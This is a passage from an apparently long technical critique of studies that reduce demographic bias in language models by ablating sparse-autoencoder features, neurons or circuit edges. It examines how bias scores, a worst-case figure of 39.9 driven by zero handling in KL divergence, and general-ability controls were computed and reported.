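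The same ablation therefore weakened an assumption about the status of CEOs and damaged correct knowledge about lawyers. Shan and Mueller write in their main text that the lawyer answers became more concentrated on the PhD, but the figures in their appendix contradict this. They also conclude that the correlation ablation preserved the model's ability to match education to jobs, but the lawyer answers count against that conclusion. The average score can still improve because real workers in most jobs have a mixture of degrees, while the model tends to repeat one answer. More varied answers can be closer to the real mixture even if the model has lost information about each job.

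Ablating the non-overlap set of attribution features chosen for race also did damage on education, raising the education score to 2.927, almost as much as ablating the education attribution features did. These features probably help the model with job-labelling tasks in general, for instance by carrying information about the job to the point where the model writes the label.

### Fluency and invalid answers

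To check whether the ablations had damaged the model's writing, Shan and Mueller measured the perplexity of its outputs with GPT-2 Large. They treat a rise as a sign of untidy formatting, such as doubled hyphens or stray full stops. The average increase for attribution features hides large differences between tasks:

| Attribution features chosen on | Change in perplexity | Change in the score those features were meant to reduce |
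|---|---|---|
| Race from names | +3.4% | −34.2% |
| Gender from jobs | +70.5% | −3.5% |
| Education from jobs | +31.0% | +75.5% |

For gender, Shan and Mueller pair the 70.5% rise in perplexity with a 6.1% reduction in bias, but the 6.1% came from ablating the features from the name task. The actual trade-off was worse. The gender labels changed far too little to explain a 70.5% increase, although perplexity can rise harmlessly because a list with varied labels is less predictable than one that repeats "Male" eight times. Shan and Mueller suggest that stereotypes about gender and work rely on features that are central to the model's general competence. Ablating features that handle the required format would also raise perplexity.

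A label counted as valid if it came from the list in the prompt. Averaged over the four feature sets, more than 93% of labels were valid in every task except labelling jobs by race, where 73.6% were. The bias scores exclude invalid labels. Some invalid labels may be signs of a broken model, but "None" also counts as invalid, and it is a reasonable reply to a question about the race of a janitor.

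Excluding answers can make a damaged model look fair. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested this with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Alam asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which of two social groups was more trustworthy. Switching off one set of heads lowered the share of biased answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's replies neither chose a group nor declined to choose, so Alam counted the result as damage. Shan and Mueller's best result for race is less open to this objection because it used features from the name task, where average validity was 93.4%.

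### Reversing the order, and a smaller model

When the label came before the item, every race ablation increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. For gender, removing the attribution or correlation features still reduced bias but also reduced name accuracy. Shan and Mueller write in their introduction that their conclusions hold for both formats, but their appendix describes the pattern in the reversed format as "fundamentally inverted".

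The race result is weaker evidence against their case than it appears. With the label first, the unablated model's racial bias was only about 0.30 bits, roughly what random labelling would produce. There was almost no measurable bias to remove, so nearly any change from ablation would be an increase.

The intervention was also different. Shan and Mueller edited the activations at whatever comes before the hyphen, which in this format is the label. By then the model has already chosen that label, so the edit can only affect labels on later lines. They also selected the features by their effect on the word after the hyphen, which here is the next job or name on the list, and the model only has to copy it.

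Changing the order of the words in the prompt reduced bias more than any ablation did. It lowered racial bias by two thirds and gender bias by a third, although accuracy at recognising race from names fell to 88.2%. The same change lowered both biases in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Similarly, Alam found that dropping an instruction to play a persona reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's share of biased answers from 96.7% to 18.0%, while switching off the ten heads that supposedly carried the bias had no measurable effect. Because the wording of the prompt matters so much more, a modest change after an ablation is hard to interpret.

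Shan and Mueller repeated the original format with Gemma-2-2B. Attribution ablation reduced gender bias by about 24%, compared with 6.1% for the larger model, but the smaller model's bias was only 0.115 bits to begin with, close to the 0.10 expected from random answers, so the reduction was less than 0.03 bits. For race, attribution ablation reduced bias by 2.5% to 3.9% and improved name accuracy by 6% to 8%. Before ablation, the model recognised race correctly only 61.8% of the time, which makes it a poor test of whether recognition survives. Prior collapse towards "bachelor" appeared again, and all the education ablations raised the education score slightly. The label-first format produced no results because the model always wrote the word first.

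### Winogender

The strongest evidence of reduced gender bias comes from a different kind of test, the Winogender sentences, in which a model has to work out who a pronoun refers to. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late. The pronoun refers to the paramedic in all three versions. There are 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and individual human judges gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

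In 240 of the sentences, a gender stereotype points to the wrong answer. In those with "she", the pronoun refers either to someone in a mostly male occupation or to the other person when the occupation is at least half female. The conditions are reversed for "he". Shan and Mueller compared the model's accuracy before and after removing the gender features they had chosen using the job task. The last column, calculated from their other figures, covers the remaining sentences with "he" or "she".

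| Features removed | All sentences | Stereotype misleads | Stereotype does not mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| Attribution | 81.4% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Correlation | 81.3% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Intersection | 81.1% | 78.3% | 85.1% |
| Non-overlap | 81.2% | 78.9% | 85.0% |

A model that relies less on stereotypes should do better on sentences where they mislead and perhaps slightly worse where they help. Removing the attribution features had this effect, shrinking the accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence from about 17 points to about 5. This helps answer an objection in *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of the test, that failures on such sentences may reflect poor pronoun resolution rather than bias. A general improvement in pronoun resolution would have raised accuracy on both kinds.

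The similarity of the four results casts doubt on Shan and Mueller's conclusion that the removed features contribute specifically to stereotype-based errors. The scores for the best and worst sets differ by only three of the 240 hard sentences. The non-overlap and correlation sets have no features in common, yet removing either produced nearly the same gain. On the job task, removing the correlation set or the intersection slightly increased gender bias, so results on that task did not predict which features would matter here.

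The model may store the stereotype in many places, so that removing any sufficiently large part of it helps. Or zeroing many active features may make the model rely less on stereotypes, regardless of which ones are zeroed. Removing random features would help to decide between these explanations, but Shan and Mueller report no such test. The random features would have to be about as active as the chosen ones for a fair comparison.

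One random set of heads would not be enough for comparison, because it could make almost any chosen set look effective or harmful. Alam switched off ten random sets in Qwen, matched by layer to the heads under study. Nine of them left the model usable, and its share of biased answers ranged from 64.1% to 100% across them, compared with 76.2% before ablation.

Rudinger and colleagues warn that Winogender can demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence, so even a perfect score would not mean that the bias is gone.

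### How far the averages support independence

Shan and Mueller regard gender bias as largely separate from the model's other abilities, and racial bias as deeply entangled with the recognition of race. The averages from the main format suggest almost the reverse. The clearest separation is for race on the job task, where ablation removed a third of the bias and lowered name accuracy by two points. Shan and Mueller base their argument for entanglement on the poor results of the correlation and intersection sets, but some choices of features working badly doesn't mean that every choice must.

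On the job task, the ablation hardly changed gender bias, so stable accuracy at recognizing gender from names is weak evidence that bias can be removed without harming that ability. The Winogender results are more informative because ablating the attribution set narrowed the gap there and left name accuracy unchanged at 87.3%. At least some reliance on gender stereotypes can therefore be removed without making the model worse at recognizing gender from names. However, ablating the same features also raised the education score from 1.692 to 2.266 bits.

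Such side effects are common even when features look separate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features corresponded to only one of these properties, but changing a feature's strength generally affected several, even though the features acted on separate parts of the activation space. Mueller and colleagues conclude that separate representations do not guarantee that changing one concept will leave others unaffected.

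Education had no control task, and Shan and Mueller did not test the ablated model's general reasoning or knowledge for any of the three attributes. Their claim that debiasing leaves core capabilities intact rests on name recognition, the fluency checks and overall accuracy on Winogender.

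## The worst-case drop: how it is computed and what the figure of 39.9 shows

The education result is unclear from the averages, because removing one set of features made the score much worse and removing another improved it. Shan and Mueller instead base their claim of entanglement on the worst individual results, which reach 39.9 "units". They don't state what a unit is, which profession the figure concerns or which features they had removed, but a likely answer can be inferred from their other numbers and the labour statistics. If that reconstruction is right, the size of the figure is mostly due to a technical choice about how to handle zeros.

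### How the worst drop works

The worst drop is the largest single deterioration after an ablation. When the model matches names to groups, Shan and Mueller compare its performance on each label before and after the ablation and take the largest fall. When the model labels jobs, they take the profession whose bias score rises most:

$$D = \max_j \left( KL_j^{\text{after}} - KL_j^{\text{before}} \right)$$

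Here $j$ runs over the 41 professions, and $KL_j$ is the divergence between the model's answers for profession $j$ and the reference distribution. A higher score is worse, so a "drop" in a job task means that the score rises.

The worst case matters because an average can hide a large change in one profession. Suppose an ablation lowers the scores of 40 professions by 0.1 bits each and raises the score of the one remaining profession by 3 bits. Anyone who asks about that profession gets a much worse answer, even though the average falls by about 0.02 bits, which looks like a slight improvement.

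Overall accuracy can hide a problem in the same way. One of the correlation ablations lowered accuracy at recognising race from names by 13.8 points. Since the four racial groups have equally many names, the model may have lost 13.8 points in every group, or about 55 points in one group and nothing in the others. Overall accuracy would fall by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the model would be much worse at recognising one group's names.

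Even the most successful ablation for race raised the scores of some jobs. Shan and Mueller report increases of 0.36 bits for janitors, 0.31 for sewers (people who sew) and 0.26 for carpenters. These increases are small. Changing just one of a job's eight answers can raise its score by 0.34 bits, as happens when a split of five, two and one becomes five and three.

### The companion measures

Shan and Mueller compute four other measures alongside the worst drop. One of them, redistribution, is the average absolute change in each label's share. For example, when they removed the education attribution features, the answers for counselors went from 25% "bachelor" and 75% "master" to 86% "bachelor" and 14% "high school". The absolute changes across the five labels add up to 1.5, so the redistribution for counselors is 1.5/5, or 0.30.

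Count instability is the percentage of professions whose number of valid answers changes by more than 25%. Each profession appears eight times, so this normally means it loses at least three answers. The ceiling/floor rate is the percentage of label shares that are exactly 0 or 1 after the ablation. Majority amplification is the largest change in any label's share of all the answers. The table shows the averages the paper reports, which don't include any for majority amplification.

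| Features removed | Redistribution | Worst drop | Count instability | Ceiling/floor rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and non-overlap | 0.091–0.092 | 4.6–4.7 units | 2.0–2.4% | no average given |
| Correlation | 0.100 | no average given | 16.1% | 56.5% |
| Intersection | 0.058 | no average given | 21.0% | 64.5% |

The researchers conclude that removing attribution features severely damages a few cases and causes little disruption elsewhere, while removing correlation features has diffuse effects. The count instability supports part of this conclusion. An average of 16.1% corresponds to six or seven of the 41 professions, and 21.0% to eight or nine, so after those ablations the scores for several professions rest on about five answers or fewer.

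Redistribution gives a different impression from the worst drop. It has a fixed maximum, which is 0.4 for education, because at most all of a profession's answers can move from one of the five labels to another. On this measure, removing attribution features changed the answers slightly less than removing correlation features did. But the averages are hard to interpret because they combine tasks with different numbers of labels. One changed answer out of eight counts as 0.125 for gender, 0.063 for race and 0.05 for education.

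Correct answers can produce a high ceiling/floor rate, which Shan and Mueller treat as a sign that an ablation has removed too much information. If the model answers "doctoral" for physicians all eight times, all five shares are 0 or 1. Before any ablation, the model gave sensible answers for teachers, six "bachelor" and two "master", which left three of the five shares at 0, a rate of 60%. Rates of 56.5% and 64.5% are therefore evidence of damage only if the rate was much lower before the ablation, and Shan and Mueller don't report that earlier rate.

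### Why education gets the largest figure

Shan and Mueller call education the riskiest of their domains because its extreme worst drops "indicate deep entanglement between educational reasoning and bias representations". They suggest this entanglement exists because associations between education and competence may be fundamental to the model's reasoning about jobs.

The comparison between domains is unfair to education because the worst drop is capped for gender and race. Scores in those two domains are measured against an even split, so they cannot exceed 1 bit for gender or 2 bits for race. The worst drop cannot exceed these limits either, however badly an ablation damages the model.

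For education, the maximum depends on the rarest category in the reference distribution. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 0.3% of American carpenters have a doctoral or professional degree. A model that always answered "doctoral" for carpenters would score 8.4 bits. Education would therefore tend to produce the largest worst drop even if an ablation damaged all three tasks equally.

### Where 39.9 could come from

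Even 8.4 bits is far below 39.9. The smallest nonzero share in the Bureau's table is 0.1%. A profession whose answers all fell in a category with that share would score $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. If 39.9 is a KL score in bits, it must involve a category with a share of zero.

The score then depends on the small number that replaces the zero. One trillionth, or $10^{-12}$, is a common choice. If all of the model's answers for a profession fall in such a category, the score is

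$$1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{10^{-12}} = 12 \log_2 10 = 39.86$$

which rounds to 39.9.

The worst drop is the difference between a profession's scores before and after the ablation. A rise to 39.86 bits gives a drop that rounds to 39.9 only if the profession started at about 0.013 bits or less. Its answers must therefore have matched the reference almost perfectly before the ablation and fallen entirely in a category with a share of zero afterwards.

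Physicians fit both conditions. The Bureau's current table lists 100.0% of physicians in every specialty as having a doctoral or professional degree, and 0.0% at every other level. If the model answered "doctoral" for physicians all eight times before the ablation, their score was exactly zero. If it answered "bachelor" all eight times afterwards, their score rose by 39.86 bits. No other profession on the list could have started so low with eight identical answers. Lawyers come closest, with a score of about 0.20 bits if the model answered "doctoral" every time.

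The model's original answers are consistent with this. "Doctoral" made up 6.7% of them, or about 22 out of 328. Of those 22, lawyers account for eight and CEOs for five. That leaves nine, enough for all eight appearances of "physician".

This is still a reconstruction, because Shan and Mueller do not state how they treat zeros or how the model labelled physicians, and their paper does not link to the code. A smaller substitute for zero could also produce a score near 39.9 if only some of the answers fell in the empty category, but $10^{-12}$ gives the published figure exactly without that assumption.

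Their normalised scores are a further check on the 39.9 figure, but an inconclusive one. The average education score before ablation is 1.692 bits, or 0.176 after they divide by the highest possible value, a ratio of 9.6. If they divided every profession's score by the same maximum, that maximum was 9.6 bits, and a score of 39.9 bits would have been impossible. But the references differ by profession, so the maximum should too. The ratio could then be 9.6 even if the maximum were 39.86 bits for a few professions and much lower for the rest.

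A "unit" could also be a percentage point. The worst drop for name tasks uses performance on each label, and one group's accuracy could fall by 39.9 points. This reading fits the education results less well, because Shan and Mueller report only KL scores, not accuracy, for the three job tasks after removing the education features. Their main results tables also give accuracy as a fraction, so a fall on that scale could be no larger than 1. The figure also cannot be the change in a label's share for one profession, because no two shares based on eight or fewer answers differ by 39.9 points.

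### The same failure with other scores

If the reconstruction is right, the failure is serious, because a model that wrongly gives a bachelor's degree as the education level of physicians would badly mislead a student who relied on it. But the score of 39.9 depends on a number that the programmer chose.

The table shows what physicians would score with different substitutes for zero. The last column gives the resulting increase in the average education score, assuming that the figure of 39.9 comes from removing the education attribution features and that the substitute affects no other profession.

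| Substitute for zero | All answers "bachelor" | One answer in eight "bachelor" | Increase in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 9.97 bits | 0.70 bits | 32% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 19.93 bits | 1.95 bits | 47% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 39.86 bits | 4.44 bits | 75.5% |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but a researcher would have reported a worst drop of about 10 units using $10^{-3}$ and about 20 using $10^{-6}$.

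The labour statistics don't justify a value as small as $10^{-12}$. The table gives percentages to one decimal place, so 0.0% can mean anything below 0.05%. A share of 0.05% would give a score of 11 bits. The United States has roughly a million physicians, so a trillionth of them is a millionth of one person. The figures also come from a household survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training* lists response, coding and sampling errors among the survey's limitations. A zero in the table means only that the survey recorded almost nobody at that level.

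An older edition of the table gives a much lower score for the same mistake. In *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, which uses figures for 2009, 0.7% of physicians and surgeons have a bachelor's as their highest degree. Answering "bachelor" every time would score 7.2 bits, 7.1 more than answering "doctoral". American physicians needed a medical degree in 2009 as they do now, so the mistake is no worse today. The score is now more than five times as high only because the recorded share fell from 0.7% to 0.0%. The 2009 edition also has a zero for physicians at the associate level, but switching from "doctoral" to "associate" would raise the score by 39.8 rather than 39.9.

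The way Shan and Mueller merged education levels could also affect the score. The Bureau uses seven levels and they use five, without stating where they put workers with some college but no degree. Among elementary school teachers, 2.8% are in that group and 0.0% have less education. If the group counts as "high school", one "high school" answer for a teacher has only a modest effect on the score, but if it counts as "associate", that answer falls in a category with a share of zero. The zeros for physicians remain however the levels are merged.

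With such a small substitute, even one unusual answer has a large effect. If seven of the eight answers for physicians are "doctoral" and one is "bachelor", the "bachelor" term alone adds

$$\frac{1}{8} \log_2 \frac{1/8}{10^{-12}} = 4.61 \text{ bits}$$

The slightly negative "doctoral" term brings the total down to 4.44, so one wrong answer about physicians scores more than four times as much as the worst possible result for gender. The total is also close to the average worst drop of 4.6 to 4.7 units that Shan and Mueller describe as dramatic.

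The average worst drop of 4.6 to 4.7 units may depend largely on one test. The results tables contain 13 scores for each set of features, covering names, race, gender and education. If the average covers these 13 tests and the drop on one of them is 39.9, that test alone contributes 3.1 units to the average.

### How much of the average is one profession

A score of 39.9 for one profession could also account for most of the increase in the average. Removing the education attribution features raised the average education score by 1.28 bits. If the 39.9 comes from this ablation, that one profession contributes 39.9/41, or 0.97 bits, of the increase. All the other professions together would contribute about 0.30 bits, an increase of 18% rather than 75.5%.

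Shan and Mueller report how 12 ablations affected education. Only three raised the average enough to include a rise of 39.9 for one profession, unless the other professions improved a lot at the same time. One removed the education attribution features, another the non-overlap features chosen for education, and the third the non-overlap features chosen for race. The resulting averages were between 2.872 and 2.969 bits, while the next highest was 2.266.

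If the answer for physicians switched from "doctoral" to something else in all three cases, that would explain this gap. It would also help explain why removing features chosen for race damaged the education score almost as much as removing features chosen for education, since the two sets of features would need little in common beyond their effect on one profession. Shan and Mueller could show whether this happened by publishing the eight answers for physicians after each ablation.

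The large average increase and the extreme worst drop may both come mainly from the same eight answers, so they are not independent evidence that education is especially fragile.

### The largest of many results

Some difficulty would remain even with a better score, because the worst drop is a maximum. Searching more results makes it more likely that an extreme drop will turn up, even if such a drop is unlikely in any single result.

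Suppose each of the 41 professions has a 5% chance of a large swing for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. If the swings are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{41} = 0.88$$

Reporting the worst profession would then show a large swing in 88% of such experiments. Some large drops may not be due to chance, but the existence of one is weak evidence.

Shan and Mueller report education scores for 41 professions after each of 12 ablations, so they searched 492 results. If each result had an independent 1% chance of a large swing, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The results are not really independent, since the same professions and prompts appear in every ablation, and this would lower the figure somewhat.

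The model always gives the same answers to the same prompts, so chance affects the result through the make-up and order of the lists. Shan and Mueller shuffled the lists only once, with a fixed random seed, and a different shuffle could give a different worst profession.

With eight answers per job, scores can also vary widely by chance. A model with no gender preference that picks "male" or "female" at random has a 7% chance of splitting its answers at least seven to one on any given job, which gives a score of 0.46 bits or more. About three of the 41 jobs would therefore look strongly stereotyped.

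However, chance is a poor explanation for the result for physicians if the model really did give the wrong degree in every case. The word "physician" appeared in eight lists with different neighbours, so one unlucky ordering could not have changed all eight answers. Chance could explain a single changed answer, and with $10^{-12}$ as the substitute, that would be enough to make physicians the worst case in most ablations.

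### What the drop shows about entanglement

The answers for counselors show that prior collapse, the shift towards "bachelor" after the attribution ablation, is a real failure. Physicians are probably a worse case, because their profession legally requires a particular degree. These cases are good evidence that setting these features to zero damaged something the model needed to match jobs with degrees.

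The size of the worst-case drop reflects how rare the wrong answer is among real workers. It doesn't show how closely the model's knowledge of degrees is entangled with bias. Suppose one group of features carried assumptions about status and a separate group carried knowledge about degrees. Deleting both groups would produce the same wrong answers about physicians and the same score of 39.9, although nothing was entangled. Bias and knowledge could also depend on exactly the same features, and the worst drop would still be modest if every category in the reference had a reasonable share.

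The education score also combines bias and knowledge. To find out whether changing one also changes the other, a test has to let them vary separately. The sentence experiment by Mueller and colleagues met this condition. Changing a feature generally affected several properties of a sentence, even when the researchers had trained the SAEs on text in which the properties were evenly distributed. This is much more direct evidence of entanglement than a large rise in one score, because it shows which properties changed together.

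An equivalent test for education could ask about jobs with a legal education requirement, such as physicians and lawyers, where the model should keep its answers, and about jobs such as CEOs, where its answer seems to reflect status. If every ablation that weakened the assumption about CEOs also damaged the answers about physicians, the case for entanglement would be stronger. This comparison can't be made for the attribution ablation from Shan and Mueller's published examples, which include answers about CEOs only after the correlation features were removed.

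### How to report a worst case

A worst-case result is still worth reporting, but it needs a score that a single zero cannot dominate. Total variation is the simplest option:

$$TV(P, R) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| P(c) - R(c) \right|$$

It measures the share of answers that would have to move to another category for the model's distribution $P$ to match the reference $R$. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when the two have no category in common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays closer to the original method. It compares both distributions with their average $M$:

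$$JS(P, R) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(R\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + R)$$

A category has a share of zero in $M$ only if it is empty in both distributions, so zeros never need to be replaced. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1.

The table applies these measures to two changes for physicians and one for elementary school teachers, with the Bureau's current figures as the reference. Each number is the increase in the score.

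| Change in the answers | KL with $10^{-12}$ | KL with $10^{-3}$ | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: one of eight goes from "doctoral" to "bachelor" | 4.44 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Physicians: all eight go from "doctoral" to "bachelor" | 39.86 | 9.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Teachers: from 75% "bachelor" and 25% "master" to all "bachelor" | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

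The complete failure for physicians is the worst of the three changes on every measure. It is 47 times as bad as the change for teachers under KL with $10^{-12}$ as the substitute, but only four times as bad under total variation. The order of the other two changes depends on the measure. One wrong answer about a physician is far worse than the change for teachers under the same KL measure, but about half as bad under total variation.

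Neither alternative takes the order of the levels into account, so "master" and "high school" count as equally wrong answers for physicians. A researcher who thinks the distance matters could use a measure that penalizes larger gaps more, but would then have to decide how far apart the levels are.

The choice of measure is only one part of a reliable report. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions from a worst case should also do the following:

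1. Collect more answers per profession. Eight identical answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that would answer differently up to 31% of the time in new lists. With 80 identical answers the limit is about 4%. For 41 professions this takes 410 lists instead of 41, each with a fresh shuffle.
2. Give an interval for every profession, and make it wide enough for the number of comparisons. With 41 professions, intervals of about 99.9% each keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%.
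3. Find out how large the worst drop is without an ablation. Run the unmodified model on two different shuffles, treat one as "before" and the other as "after", and record the largest increase. After many repetitions, this shows what size of worst drop the shuffling alone can produce.
4. Confirm the worst case on new data. Use half of the lists to find the profession with the largest drop, then report its score on the other half. A profession that came out worst partly by chance will usually look better the second time.
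5. Name the profession and print its answers before and after the ablation. "Physicians went from eight 'doctoral' to eight 'bachelor'" would let readers judge the mistake for themselves, without knowing how the researcher handled zeros.

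## Checking whether general abilities survive

The education score mixes bias with knowledge, so it cannot replace a control test, which measures an ability separately from the bias, before and after the intervention. Researchers who have run such tests report very different losses of general ability. One group found almost no loss, while another found that a small model lost about a fifth of its score on two language tests.

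### Choosing the tests

Some abilities depend on the same information as the bias. A model needs to know about gender to work out who "she" refers to, and about occupations to say what degree a lawyer needs. Removing a bias feature is most likely to impair these abilities. Mathematics and general knowledge have little to do with the bias, so a loss there suggests that the intervention has damaged the model more broadly.

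Shan and Mueller tested only near abilities, so they could have missed damage to far ones. Testing only far abilities is also insufficient, because a model that can no longer tell men's names from women's might still solve equations.

A test can reveal damage only if the model does well on it beforehand. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If a model scores 32% and an intervention destroys everything it knows about the subject, it will still score about 25%, which is 78% of its original score. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing score $g$ first:

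$$\text{retention above chance} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - g}{s_{\text{before}} - g}$$

Here $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the scores before and after the intervention. In the example, the result is 0 instead of 78%.

A small net change can also hide many changed answers. Suppose that after an intervention, a model gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right on a 1,000-question test, and 30 right that it used to get wrong. Its score falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{40+30}/1000$, or 0.84 percentage points. The fall could easily be chance, although the intervention changed at least 70 answers. Reporting the number of questions changed in each direction is more informative than reporting only the difference.

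The control questions should also not be used to build the intervention. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a correcting vector to a model's activations only when a classifier detects bias. The researchers trained the classifier on questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, and on 10,266 examples from MMLU. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.40 points in six models, but the classifier may have learned not to flag such questions. ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions not used in training, are better controls here, and scores on them changed by at most 0.2 points.

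### Fairness Pruning

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) make the strongest claim that bias and ability are separate, in *Fairness Pruning*. They removed individual neurons from three small open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, whose training data included a lot of Spanish.

To find the neurons, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in a single demographic word. In one pair, either a man or a woman approaches a police officer on the street, and both prompts break off after "The officer assumed". The English set has 70 pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion.

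Each neuron in these models multiplies two numbers, one for its content and one that controls how much of the content passes through. Martra and colleagues recorded the product and compared it between the two prompts:

$$\text{BiasScore}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \mu\left(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\right) - \mu\left(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\right) \right|$$

Here $a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}$ and $a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on the two prompts of pair $p$, $\mu$ is the average over the tokens, and $P$ is the set of pairs for one category. If a neuron averages 0.8 on the prompt about the man and 0.5 on the one about the woman, or the reverse, that pair contributes 0.3.

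The researchers then removed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons at a time by setting their weights to zero. They tested general abilities after four of the removals from Llama-3.2-1B. Besides MMLU, they used the harder ARC questions, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Retention is the score as a percentage of the original, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

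| Test | Score before | Range of retention | Largest loss as a share of the score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.0% | 98.87–101.34% | 5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.2% | 97.93–98.84% | 6% |
| HellaSwag, English | 64.2% | 99.78–100.03% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag, Spanish | 47.3% | 99.37–100.19% | 1.3% |
| WikiText (perplexity) | 11.99 | 98.91–99.72% | – |

The 20 results average 99.49%. Martra and colleagues conclude that demographic processing and general abilities rely on "dissociable circuits", meaning parts of the network that one can disturb separately.

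MMLU is a poor control for this model, which scores only 7 points above chance on it. Martra and colleagues dropped several other tests for the same reason, including a set of school mathematics problems of which the model solved only 5.5%, so the study has no mathematics control. Results on both WikiText and ARC-Challenge got worse in all four experiments, although the study describes WikiText as the only test with a loss in every one. The ARC-Challenge loss averaged about 5% of the score above chance. Llama-3.2-3B is a better subject because it scores 57.8% on MMLU. Removing five neurons chosen for religion hardly changed that score.

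The tests also missed the most important cases. In their abstract, Martra and colleagues pair the figure of 99.49% with a limit of 40 neurons, but they never tested general abilities after removing more than 20. They tested abilities for six of their 20 combinations of model, category and number of neurons, none of which involved Salamandra. The combination with the largest effect on religious bias in English, 20 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, was not among the six.

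Removing the neurons also did not reliably reduce bias. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The bias score for these questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing five neurons lowered the score for religion from 5.33% to 3.67%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five raised it from 6.00% to 6.67%, but removing 20 lowered it to 1.50%. On the questions with enough information to answer, removing the same 20 neurons changed the score from 3.84% in favour of the stereotype to 1.67% against it. Over the whole of BBQ, none of the eight removals from Llama-3.2-1B lowered the scores for both kinds of question.

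Some of these changes are very small. The religion part of BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions, so switching five answers from one group to the other is enough to lower the score from 5.33% to 3.67%.

The absolute value in the formula helps explain the inconsistency because, as with Shan and Mueller's attribution scores, it leads to selecting neurons that push against a stereotype as well as those that push towards it. Removing the same five neurons made one continuation less hostile, with a police officer threatening to search a Black man instead of shooting him, but introduced neighbours who "started to hate them" in another about a Latino family. Martra and colleagues propose also scoring the direction of each neuron's effect, using pairs of prompts where they know beforehand which one leads to the biased answer.

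A neuron may also score high only because it detects which group the text mentions, which is demographic recognition rather than bias. The study did not test whether the models could still tell the groups apart.

The high retention is therefore weak evidence for separate circuits. Twenty neurons are 0.015% of the 131,072 in Llama-3.2-1B, and Martra and colleagues point out that language models tolerate the loss of some neurons well. Better evidence would be a removal that substantially reduced bias and left both near and far abilities intact.

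### Cutting connections in GPT-2 and Llama-2

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) found much more damage. They intervened on edges, the connections that carry the output of one component (such as an attention head or MLP block) to another. They used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, all older than the models in the Fairness Pruning study.

Their test sentences included "Afghan people are so", repeated with 224 nationalities, and sentences in which everyone scolds or praises a person in one of 320 professions. For each sentence, they took the ten most likely next words and added up the probabilities of the positive words for nationalities, or the male words for professions. They scored each edge by estimating how much this total would change if the edge carried the signal from a neutral sentence instead. The neutral sentences used "Emirati" as the nationality and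 "broadcaster" as the profession.

They then replaced the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 Small (1.2% of all its edges), the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Large (0.12%) and the top 3,000 in Llama-2 (0.19%). CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable English. CoNLL-2003 tests named entity recognition, the ability to find names of people, places and organisations in text.

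| Model | Sentences used to find the edges | Change in bias | Change in CoLA | Change in CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality, after "As expected" | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | Profession, scolded | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | Profession, praised | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
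| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, after "As expected" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | Profession, scolded | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Profession, praised | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality, after "As expected" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2 | Profession, scolded | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |
| Llama-2 | Profession, praised | −25.0% | −7.1% | −3.9% |

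Chandna and colleagues conclude that removing bias and keeping other abilities fundamentally trade off, but their results are more mixed. In GPT-2 Small, reducing nationality bias by about a third lowered scores on both tests by up to a fifth. In Llama-2, a similar reduction left scores almost unchanged for one form of the sentence. For professions in GPT-2 Large, the CoLA score fell by more than the bias did.

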